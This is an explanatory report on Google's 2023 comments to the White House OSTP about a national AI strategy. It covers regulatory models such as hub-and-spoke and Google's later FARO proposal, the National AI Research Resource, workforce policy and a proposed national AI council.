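# Google's 2023 Comments to the White House on National AI Priorities

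## The White House request and Google's reply

In the summer of 2023, Google sent the White House its views on what a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) should contain. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, had invited companies, researchers and members of the public to comment, and the Biden administration planned to use the answers to write a National AI Strategy. Google's reported proposals covered who should regulate AI, how the country should build research capacity and a skilled workforce, and how government should buy and use the technology.

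Congress created OSTP in 1976, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*. The office can shape what a president orders, but it does not write binding rules for companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. It had just issued the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was running its own consultation that spring on how to hold AI developers accountable.

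### What OSTP asked

OSTP's request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a US agency asks for comments, is dated May 23, 2023. In a White House fact sheet of the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the administration gave as its reason that the country had to manage AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Axios' *White House pushes forward on responsible AI* (2023) reported that lawmakers around the world were struggling to keep up with generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), and that the eventual strategy would combine public input with the administration's own projects.

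OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on May 26, with responses due by July 7. Each person or organization could send one response of at most ten pages, not counting the cover page and references. The notice contained 29 questions, many with several parts, which was too many to answer in depth within the page limit. OSTP let respondents choose which topics to address.

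Eight of the White House's questions concerned rights, safety and national security, and this group also covered greenhouse gas emissions. Five dealt with equity and civil rights, three with democracy, seven with economic growth and jobs, and five with public services. The last question was open to any other comments.

Google's reported proposals bear on only some of these questions. In question 1, OSTP asked what measures were needed to protect people's rights and safety, and "Which specific entities should develop and implement these measures?" The second part bears on the choice between existing regulators and a new AI agency. Question 2 was about using NIST's framework and the White House's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to address harms from particular kinds of system, such as large language models. Question 3 covered voluntary and mandatory oversight, with registration, certification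 and licensing in other industries as possible models. Question 22 covered the AI workforce. Questions 24 to 27 covered the government's own use of AI: the most cost-effective uses, the sharing of resources and expertise between agencies, safeguards in the systems that agencies buy, and the risks of bringing generative AI into federal services.

Google's reported support for a national research resource does not fit well under any of the numbered topics. OSTP said its list covered research and development less fully because other recent requests had addressed it, including one about that resource. Respondents could still raise the subject under the open-ended final question.

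### What a comment can do

A comment on an RFI carries less legal weight than a comment on a proposed regulation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that an agency issuing a binding rule must generally publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before it settles the final text. An RFI comes earlier, contains no draft rule and may never lead to one. OSTP promised to consider each comment but took on no obligation to adopt any. It also specified that responses were not offers the government could accept to form a contract, so a company that sells technology to federal agencies could not use its comment as a bid.

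A comment can put arguments and information in front of officials and put the sender's position on the public record. Researchers disagree about how much comments change policy, even for proposed rules, which have been studied much more than RFIs. Early studies found little evidence that taking part gave businesses outsized influence. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A more recent analysis by Alexander Love, included in the same review, covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Officials may cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court,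 a motive that hardly applies to an RFI.

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests. They could not test the comments' influence because many of those consultations had produced no regulation. They found that universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length, while businesses relied more on their own standing and experience. This pattern across hundreds of firms may not hold for Google, but it gives some reason to treat a company's comment as a statement of what the company wants and to look elsewhere for evidence that the policy would work.

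### What is on record about Google's reply

According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, Google strongly opposed a single new AI "super regulator" and supported flexible, risk-based frameworks such as NIST's. MeriTalk also reported that most of Google's comments addressed the need for a robust federal AI workforce. Google asked Congress to authorize and fund a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers, and proposed a national council to look for gaps in AI research and development. Potomac Officers Club's *Google, IBM Recommend Government Implementation of AI Regulation Supporting Innovation* summarizes a report by FedScoop, another trade outlet, that Google wanted the government to reform its acquisition policies so that agencies could adopt AI more easily. According to the same summary, Google suggested reviving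 the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary federal body that had issued its final report in 2021, as an alternative to the council.

The record is limited to two trade reports, from FedScoop and MeriTalk, because the Potomac Officers Club item only restates FedScoop's. The two are probably not fully independent, since their sentences on the "super regulator" are nearly the same. MeriTalk attributed that position to Google and IBM jointly but quoted only IBM, so its report does not show how Google worded its objection or any exceptions it made. MeriTalk put workforce first, while procurement and defense stand out in the summary of FedScoop's story. Both may be fair selections from the same ten pages, but they do not show how much weight Google gave each proposal.

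The exact date of Google's comments is unclear. MeriTalk dated IBM's comments July 7 and placed Google's in the same week. It counted 491 comments in all.

### Two other Google documents from the same weeks

Google published or filed two other statements on AI policy in the seven weeks before OSTP's deadline. They cover some of the same subjects as the OSTP filing, and it is easy to attribute a quotation to the wrong document.

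| Document | Date | Addressee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | May 19, 2023 | Governments in general | AI policy as a whole |
| NTIA filing | June 12, 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability |
| OSTP filing | Week of July 7, 2023 | OSTP | Priorities for a National AI Strategy |

The NTIA filing answered a request from April. More than 1,400 comments arrived by the June 12 due date, according to Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*, and the big AI developers disagreed over which agency should oversee the technology. OSTP listed NTIA's request among those whose responses it would also draw on, so Google's June filing was in principle an input to the national strategy as well. However, the wording of Google's later filing can't be inferred from the June one.

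Google's white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came out four days before the date on OSTP's request, so it cannot have been a reply. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced it in a blog post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). The post addressed governments generally and praised efforts in Singapore and the United Kingdom alongside NIST's framework. The white paper has three parts, headed opportunity, responsibility and security. Google argued that a policy should advance all three goals, "not any one at the expense of the others."

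Under opportunity, Google predicted that economies that embraced AI would grow faster than those slower to adopt it. It recommended more public investment in basic research, shared computing and data for academics and smaller firms, broader technical education, and easier immigration for AI specialists. It also asked for legal changes in which it had a direct commercial stake. These included a framework for the incidental use of personal information on the open web in training AI models, and copyright law that allows "appropriate and fair use" of protected works while leaving publishers and creators some control.

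The responsibility part is mostly about regulation. Google wanted governments to direct existing regulators in fields such as banking or medicine to explain how their powers apply to AI and to update their enforcement. High-risk systems would need documentation of their intended uses and known risks, and a risk assessment by independent experts from inside or outside the company. Google considered a system high-risk if its intended use carried a material risk of significant harm to people or property, or threatened access to essential services. It acknowledged that rules aimed at the riskiest applications can deter innovation in the applications where AI could do the most good.

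The security part covers trade controls on AI software that governments consider a security risk, action against disinformation, and faster government adoption of AI. In the same part, Google asked governments to consider thresholds of size or capability at which an AI system might need additional oversight. This fits a little awkwardly with the definition of high risk by application, because such a threshold would apply to a system regardless of its intended use.

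Some of the white paper's recommendations match what the trade press reported from the July OSTP filing. Acquisition reform and a larger supply of AI talent are goals in both. However, the white paper's recommendations include nothing like the proposed council. The white paper is good evidence of Google's general outlook in May 2023, but it supports only a plausible guess about the contents of the July filing.

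### What became of the strategy

On October 30, 2023, less than four months after comments closed, President Biden signed a long order on the development and use of AI, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023). According to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, by congressional analysts Harris and Jaikaran (2024), it directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions. A year later the administration published a list of results, *Key AI Accomplishments* (White House, 2024). The list included pilot projects in which the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security used AI to address vulnerabilities in government networks. OSTP had asked about a similar use in question 6, but that does not show that any comment led to the pilots.

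It is unclear whether the Biden administration ever published its National AI Strategy. No strategy by that name has come to light, and neither has an announcement that the administration dropped it. The most likely explanation is that the executive order took over much of the strategy's purpose, but that is an inference from the timing.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) later described it as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new plan, and on February 6 OSTP issued another public RFI. While the 2023 request had opened with rights and safety, the new one aimed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies needlessly burdensome requirements, according to NITRD, the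 federal computing research program through which OSTP published it.

Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) reports that this second consultation drew over 10,000 comments. That is about twenty times MeriTalk's count for 2023. Google responded again, this time putting investment in AI and the energy to run it near the top of its list. That reply also went to OSTP, so it is another document that could be confused with the July 2023 filing.

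The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) listed its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Some of the press called the plan a national strategy. InfoQ's headline, for example, was *The White House Releases National AI Strategy Focused on Innovation* (2025). Later mentions of the US "national AI strategy" may therefore refer to the Trump plan rather than the document for which Google wrote its 2023 comments.

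The Action Plan contains 103 recommendations. According to the audit in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented another 54 by August 27, 2026. Work was in progress on nine more, and the auditors could not verify progress on the remaining 33 from public sources.

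## Existing regulators or a new AI agency

Trade press coverage suggests that Google's July 2023 comments favored existing regulators over a single AI "super regulator," although MeriTalk and FedScoop quoted only IBM on the latter. According to MeriTalk, Google and IBM also wanted the government to fully implement NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. FedScoop also reported support for NIST leading on trustworthy AI, and for flexible, risk-based rules rather than the approach of the European Union's AI Act.

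Europe's AI Act, still a bill in July 2023, also sorts uses of AI by risk. Its high-risk categories included employment and essential services such as credit scoring, as Shahi and Conner (2023) pointed out in the reply to OSTP from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The more important difference is probably that the Act would be legally binding, while companies could ignore NIST's framework.

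Google stated its position most clearly in its June 2023 filing with NTIA. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar*, a repost of a CNBC story, quotes Google as supporting "a hub-and-spoke approach," in which a central agency such as NIST informs the regulators of each sector, "rather than a 'Department of AI.'" Google argued that AI raises different problems in finance and in health care, and that regulators who know each field would handle its problems better than a new agency issuing "upstream rules," which apply to the technology before anyone has put it to a particular use.

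### How the hub-and-spoke model works

NIST is the hub and writes the voluntary guidance. Sector regulators, such as bank supervisors and medicines agencies, are the spokes. Each regulator uses technical advice from NIST to work out how its existing law applies to AI, and tells the companies it oversees what it expects. It also writes binding rules if its law allows. The regulator then inspects, investigates and imposes penalties. If an agency's law does not cover a problem, Congress has to extend the law.

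In its May 2023 white paper, Google also proposed that sector regulators show companies how to prove compliance by following international standards, such as the ISO 42001 series, and report regularly on gaps in capacity that make compliance or oversight difficult. Those reports would be important because the hub-and-spoke model depends on every regulator having enough people who understand AI.

Suppose, for example, that a bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications, and the model turns down qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods. NIST's guidance would help the bank test for that kind of bias. The bank's regulators, some of which had already acted, would set the rules. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) affirmed that lenders must explain why they refuse credit, even when they rely on a complex algorithm, as Garcia, McPherson and colleagues (2023) note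 in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a technology policy nonprofit's reply to OSTP. The regulators could then investigate the bank and penalize it, without the need for a new agency.

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model that can find and exploit weaknesses in the software of hospitals, banks and power companies. Each sector's regulator could tell its own companies to strengthen their defenses, but none of them supervises the developer. NIST could publish a test for hacking ability, but the developer could decline to run it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which covers much of the economy, might act if the developer had misled its customers, though probably only after the damage was done. NIST, as the hub, could therefore give advice, but no regulator is the obvious spoke to turn that advice into a rule.

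### Google's rules for high-risk systems

The white paper's safety rules covered systems whose intended use could seriously harm people or property or threaten access to essential services. Besides documentation and an expert risk assessment, Google wanted companies to list known inappropriate uses, advise the businesses that deploy the system, and disclose the assessment's results, with protection for trade secrets. It also wanted proportionate penalties for violations and a reasonable opportunity to fix problems, because the technology was so new.

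These would have been legal requirements, which go further than what Google seemed willing to accept in press accounts of the OSTP filing. They would probably cover the bank's loan model, if credit counts as an essential service. They might not cover the model with hacking ability, because its developer could truthfully say it meant to build a general assistant. Google's suggested thresholds for size or capability could close that gap, but Google proposed no numbers and named no body to apply them. Elsewhere in the paper, Google wrote that some of AI's challenges "may require new organizations and institutions," a softer position than the flat opposition the press reported in July.

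### The 2023 dispute over a new agency

Of the passages MeriTalk quoted, IBM's made the fullest case for relying on existing agencies. IBM wanted "precision regulation," which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. It argued that agencies in finance, health, transportation and consumer protection already had the expertise, and that the administration should empower "every agency to be an AI agency." The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told OSTP much the same. CCIA (2023) warned that a new agency would lack subject expertise, would probably duplicate existing regulation and would stifle investment.

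Companies that would have to obey a new agency have an obvious interest in this argument, but it also had support outside industry. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, wanted AI systems to be certified before they were deployed. In a post that Newsio quotes, she argued that the certification process should depend on what the system is for, and that existing agencies should keep their jurisdiction and "assert it." The Washington Examiner described a practical difficulty with a single agency, which would either have to spread itself across every use of AI or write rules so broad that they suited neither a hospital nor a transportation company.

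Regulators who know a sector do not necessarily know AI, however. Garcia and colleagues wrote that sector regulators do not always have the resources or technologists they need, and that AI is too wide-ranging and complex for "disjointed regulatory efforts."

The best-known proposal for a new agency came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress in May 2023 that developers of advanced AI should need a license from one. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, took a similar position. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that rules for highly capable foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) would be "best implemented by a new government agency." OpenAI's leaders also wanted an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict systems above a certain capability. Critics replied that licensing would protect the companies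 already in the lead and burden open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

Google and OpenAI were partly answering different questions. Altman wanted to license the development of the most powerful models, while Google was writing about how particular industries use AI. Bank regulators' expertise is a good reason to have them oversee a model used for lending, but hardly a reason to have them oversee one that can hack computers. Google's Kent Walker seems to have recognized this distinction. He told The Washington Post in June 2023 that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to oversee the licensing of large language models, although he thought government should look at the technology more broadly and that NIST was well placed to lead.

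The Washington Examiner also objected that NIST has no authority to enforce rules and would need more power from Congress. This matters little for the loan model, because sector regulators handle enforcement under the hub-and-spoke approach, but it is a serious problem for any system that no sector regulator covers. Google did not address such systems in the argument to NTIA quoted in the press.

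Advocacy groups gave OSTP different views on who should regulate AI, but they agreed that voluntary guidance was not enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, did not call for a new agency. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), it asked for mandatory testing and reporting, with the Justice Department, the FTC and the CFPB among the enforcers. EPIC therefore agreed with Google on using existing agencies and, judging by the white paper, on making some assessments compulsory. But it was much stricter than Google about systems that failed, and wanted to ban those that did not meet minimum standards of accuracy, safety and nondiscrimination.

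Shahi and Conner wanted agencies to use their existing powers and Congress to designate a specialized AI regulator. The president would order every agency to publish, within 90 days, a plan for using its current authority against harms from AI. Congress would then expand an existing agency or create a new one to regulate AI, and would require government approval before anyone deployed the riskiest applications.

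Public Knowledge proposed a similar hybrid. In its comments, Garcia and colleagues wrote that industry leaders including Google would warmly welcome an expert federal regulator with power to make and enforce rules, but their evidence for Google is weak. They cite a March 2023 blog post by Walker. In the passage they quote, Walker calls for sound government policies but doesn't mention a new regulator. His "not opposed" remark would have been better evidence, although it still expressed less support than they claimed.

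### From hub-and-spoke to FARO

A year later, Google still defended the same model. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker (2024) listed "Empower existing agencies" and "Adopt a hub-and-spoke model," and again gave NIST as the example of a hub. He argued that the country has no "Department of Engines" and no single law for all uses of electricity. He also called on government to "make every agency an AI agency," nearly the phrase IBM had used with OSTP. His other principles included regulating what AI systems produce rather than the science behind them, filling gaps in existing law, and taking a national approach when state legislatures had more than 600 AI bills before them.

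In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) to set and check safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Industry would pay for FARO, and a federal agency would supervise it. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. The proposal drew partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Such bodies write and enforce binding rules for their members, but the supervising agency has the final veto. FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and the organization could pay market salaries to attract technical staff.

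A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training had used 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Google considered this a poor measure of risk because it includes some harmless models and leaves out some dangerous ones. Google wanted NIST or FARO to promptly replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

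Each member would publish its own safety framework, with risk thresholds, measures to match them, security for unreleased models and a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. Outside auditors would conduct a "procedural" audit once a year, checking whether the company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Google planned for the audits to use common standards once FARO had adopted some.

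The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. Before they finalized the report, the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections, which resembles the time to cure in the 2023 white paper. The final report would go to FARO confidentially. It is a little unclear how much of this would be compulsory. The paper says companies "could be required" to undergo audits against common standards in the longer term, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as voluntary. Google also did not specify whether FARO could stop a release.

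Google still wanted existing law, amended where necessary, to govern all AI below the frontier. It asked for some new federal requirements, including protections for children who use chatbots and watermarks in AI-generated media, but saw no need for a new regulator in these areas.

### Reversal or extension

The argument that FARO is a reversal is based on Google's 2023 NTIA filing, which opposed a new agency that would issue upstream rules. FARO would be a new body issuing such rules, and it would examine how a company builds and tests a model before anyone uses it. Such examination is also in tension with Walker's 2024 principle of regulating outputs, which he repeated in July 2026 in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), a podcast interview about FARO. He said there that regulators should not prescribe how developers reach a safety goal.

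There is also a good case for an extension. The May 2023 white paper had already brought up capability thresholds and new institutions, and Walker had said he could accept a licensing regulator for large language models. FARO would not be a government department, and it would leave the loan model to the bank's regulators. NIST would keep a technical role. The new body would mainly deal with the hacking model, which the hub-and-spoke approach had never handled well. Google cited recent advances in cybersecurity and biology as a reason for new safeguards.

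On balance, Google's later policy seems to extend its 2023 position, with a real change on one point. In 2023 Google wanted existing agencies to make the rules, and by 2026 it accepted that frontier models needed their own rule-maker. Both positions are compatible with opposing a single regulator for all AI, as the press reported Google did in its OSTP filing.

### Objections to FARO

The most direct criticism concerns independence. Gondwe (2026), a journalism scholar, observed in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that the regulated companies would help fund FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wanted the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race," which could make any delay look like a threat to the country. Gondwe did not reject the plan, but he wanted a public-interest majority on the board, legally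 required and independently administered funding, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between FARO and the companies.

Gondwe also objected to the line between frontier and everyday AI. Existing law works best when there is a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution. In his example, managers use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision may be legal, but together they change who holds power. This criticism applies equally to the hub-and-spoke model and FARO, since both rely on existing law for such cases.

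Much of the wider debate has been about a similar plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. On July 14, 2026, he proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on FINRA. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and testing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Altman called the idea "thoughtful" and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making testing mandatory.

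FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn cites an SLCG Economic Consulting analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted. In the first year, FINRA applied the label to no firms, while SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former federal AI officials and a colleague compared industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. They proposed keeping industry money out of standard-setting and spending it on shared testing tools. That would substantially change FARO, which would take industry money and set the standards itself.

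When his interviewer suggested that big companies might use FARO to keep out competitors, Walker said its designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives. He did not say how many board seats industry should have.

Government supervision may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor, argued that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 almost every federal agency answers to the White House, so the president could control any AI regulator by firing its head. He preferred an independent standards board with outside auditors, modeled on international accounting, where public authorities can veto appointments to the board but have no other power over it. Other critics want a larger government role. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined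 Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a September 2026 letter asking the Senate to have government, "not AI companies," set binding standards. The letter does not mention FARO.

The Trump administration has shown interest in the industry model. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Congress has since received stronger proposals. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. This requirement is much closer to what Altman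 asked for in 2023 than to anything Google has proposed.

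## Research funding, workforce and a national council

In its OSTP comments, Google also asked for public money and new public institutions. Of the proposals MeriTalk reported, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has progressed the most since then, although Congress still has not passed the law Google asked for.

### The National AI Research Resource

Much AI research takes more computing power and data than most academics can get. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) called this an "access divide" separating well-resourced companies and universities from everyone else, and argued that it limited who could do AI research and which ideas they could try. The research institutes AI Now and Data & Society (2021) traced the imbalance to the big companies' advertising businesses, which had given them large supplies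 of computing power and web data.

In a 2020 law, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to set up the task force. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organizations. They published their plan in January 2023, six months before Google's comments.

NAIRR was planned as a shared service. A federal agency would house the program, and an independent operator would run a website where researchers could apply for what they needed. Outside providers, chosen and paid by federal agencies, would supply the computing, including supercomputers and commercial cloud services. Teams working with legally protected data, such as medical records, would use a secure zone with stricter controls. Researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses would be eligible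 to use NAIRR. Google would be too large to qualify, although it could be a provider.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million, so that newer equipment would keep arriving as the old aged. The operator would need another $55 million to $65 million a year.

On July 28, 2023, three weeks after OSTP's deadline, members of Congress introduced a bill based on the plan. U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) would have given NSF a year to establish NAIRR, with a free tier of access and a significant share of the computing set aside for work on subjects such as privacy, ethics and safety. Subject to funding, the bill required NAIRR's resources to include public cloud providers. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it never became law.

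The executive branch moved faster. President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, and the pilot began in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, including Google. In NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, which announced the pilot, Kent Walker promised Google's "cutting-edge tools, compute and datasets" but gave no dollar value. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing Forbes, put Microsoft's donation at $20 million and Nvidia's at $30 million, both in credits for cloud and other infrastructure.

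The pilot continued after President Trump revoked that order and ran past its planned end in January 2026. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot has connected about 900 research teams and educators from all 50 states with AI resources. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations center with a similar institution in Texas.

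That is about $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the lowest figure the task force gave for running NAIRR. The award covers management and coordination but not research or infrastructure, such as computers, according to GrantExec's summary of the funding offer, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

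In April 2026, four senators, two from each party, introduced a new, shorter bill, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026). It does not specify a funding amount, and it drops the 2023 bill's requirements on cloud providers and on computing for safety and ethics projects. It also adds AI skills for the American workforce as one of NAIRR's two purposes. In June, the House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0. As of early September, LegiScan's tracking page for the House bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further action, and there is no sign that either version has since become law.

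Google's comments probably made little difference to this. The task force had already published its plan, and other companies supported NAIRR too. TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, also asked OSTP to support funding for it, and IBM endorsed the 2023 bill.

### Who gains from NAIRR

Google sells cloud computing, so it had a commercial interest in NAIRR, a program that might spend $2.25 billion, partly on cloud services. OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), a collection of 84 comments on how to design the program, includes submissions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM.

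AI Now Institute and Data & Society used the same consultation to oppose NAIRR. They argued that only the big technology companies could supply enough computing any time soon, so NAIRR would have to license it from them. A program meant to open up AI research would then send public money to the companies that dominated it and make them harder to regulate. The two institutes also thought the task force viewed AI research too narrowly. Researchers in law, anthropology and history need little computing to study the harm AI does, and the institutes wanted to spend the money on scholarships and on neglected fields like these.

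Andrew Moore, then director of Google Cloud AI, rejected the charge of commercial motives. In FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, he said that none of the large AI companies thought one firm should be the sole supplier, and that researchers should be able to choose among several clouds. That would prevent a monopoly but wouldn't answer the institutes' main complaint, because the money would still go to the same small group of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

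Later events partly support each side. Two university supercomputer centers lead the permanent program, and the Energy Department extended the life of one of its supercomputers for the pilot, so NAIRR has not depended entirely on the big companies. Several of those companies gave credits away instead of selling them. But researchers who use free credits learn the donor's products, and the companies could later charge for the credits if the federal budget grows.

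The public case for NAIRR still seems good because the shortage in universities is real, whatever Google stands to earn. In FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of the 2026 bill, argued that it would keep a small number of large companies from shaping AI research alone. Almost the same concern led the two institutes to oppose the original idea. Whether Booker is right depends largely on who supplies the computing, which the new Senate bill leaves open.

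Self-interest is easier to see in what companies later asked the government to study. In 2025, OSTP invited comments on a new federal plan for AI research, separate from the 2023 strategy. According to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships*, Google wanted continued investment in areas including algorithms and chip design. IBM favored smaller, open-source models built for particular tasks, and Anthropic favored research into how AI models work internally. These are all reasonable subjects, but each company asked for research that looked a lot like its own work.

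### A federal workforce and a wider talent pipeline

Google called for a federal AI workforce and a broader talent pipeline, according to MeriTalk. It is a little unclear whose employees Google had in mind, since "federal" suggests government employees, while a broader pipeline would also supply private companies.

The hub-and-spoke model gives Google a reason to care about government staff in particular. TechNet quoted a warning from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) that few parts of government had invested adequately in a digital workforce. To address this, TechNet proposed a National Digital Reserve Corps, a pool of people with technical credentials whom agencies could call on for help.

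Google's May 2023 white paper is more detailed but mainly about the national labor market. Its main proposal for civil servants was to teach them about AI so they could make better policy and investments. For everyone else, Google recommended more science and computing in schools, along with scholarships and research fellowships. It wanted governments to encourage employers to hire people without four-year degrees who had learned their skills at community colleges, in the military or on the job. Career certificates in fields such as data analytics would help these applicants prove what they knew. Google also wanted faster access to visas and citizenship for AI and computer science workers and their spouses. It recommended retraining people whose jobs AI displaced, partly through programs shared by companies in the same industry.

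Google hires many of these specialists, so a larger supply would make its own recruiting easier, though that doesn't make the proposals bad. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, told OSTP that American universities train thousands of skilled students each year who have no clear way to stay in the country. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked Congress for better science and technology education at all levels. But having more specialists may do little for federal agencies that cannot match private salaries. Google seems to have recognized this problem by 2026, when it made market-rate pay a selling point of FARO.

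The results so far are mostly bills. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved three that would expand AI education through NSF, teach AI literacy in schools, and fund fellowships and training for people who build or evaluate trustworthy AI. According to the committee's descriptions, none of them deals with visas or with hiring at federal agencies in general. The committee also voted down an amendment that would have allowed up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools, which was close to what Google's white paper proposed for people without degrees. NSF had been canceling grants since April 2025, and Washington Technology reported that some of them were for expanding access to AI education.

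In its June 2026 paper, Google put less weight on producing AI specialists and more on helping other workers adjust. The paper didn't mention visas. It began with the need for better labor data, since nobody knew how AI would change employment, and Google offered to help the states match job seekers' skills with what employers needed.

Google's main training proposal was for "earn-and-learn" programs, in which people are paid while they train. Employers may hesitate to teach skills that a worker can take to a competitor, so Google wanted public funding to offset some of the risk. The advantage is that companies know which skills they need, but the government could end up paying for training that employers would have provided anyway. Google did not explain how to prevent that. It also described its own initiatives to train over 300,000 American workers and all six million of the country's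 educators, which could benefit Google because many of these people could become users of its products.

Google was more cautious about unemployment insurance. It thought the federal government might need to strengthen the system if evidence showed that AI was raising unemployment. Possible changes included benefits that workers could carry between jobs, broader wage insurance and help in finding new work. Google did not say how large an increase in unemployment should trigger these changes. The 2023 white paper had also recommended portable benefits and retraining, so the insurance proposals add to the earlier policy.

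### The proposed council

MeriTalk gives the proposed body's full name as the National AI Security and Competitiveness Council. The name suggests that Google wanted the council to compare the United States with foreign rivals as well as look for research gaps. The reported alternative, a revived NSCAI, could have built on the commission's earlier work.

Congress created NSCAI in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2019 to work out how AI could meet the country's security and defense needs. The commission could only make recommendations, but these covered much more than weapons. In 2020, the year Congress ordered the NAIRR plan, the commission called for shared computing for researchers. Stanford University's AI institute was campaigning for the same thing, so the plan can't be credited to the commission alone. NSCAI also backed the digital reserve corps. Google's requests for a research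 resource and a federal AI workforce were therefore close to the commission's recommendations.

NSCAI's membership was its weak point. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, led the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. AI Now Institute and Data & Society called it "a very conflicted body" and said it was unsurprising that such a group would favor NAIRR. A new council could have the same problem, since any gap it identified might lead to a federal program that paid its members' companies. MeriTalk's report does not mention who would have sat on Google's council.

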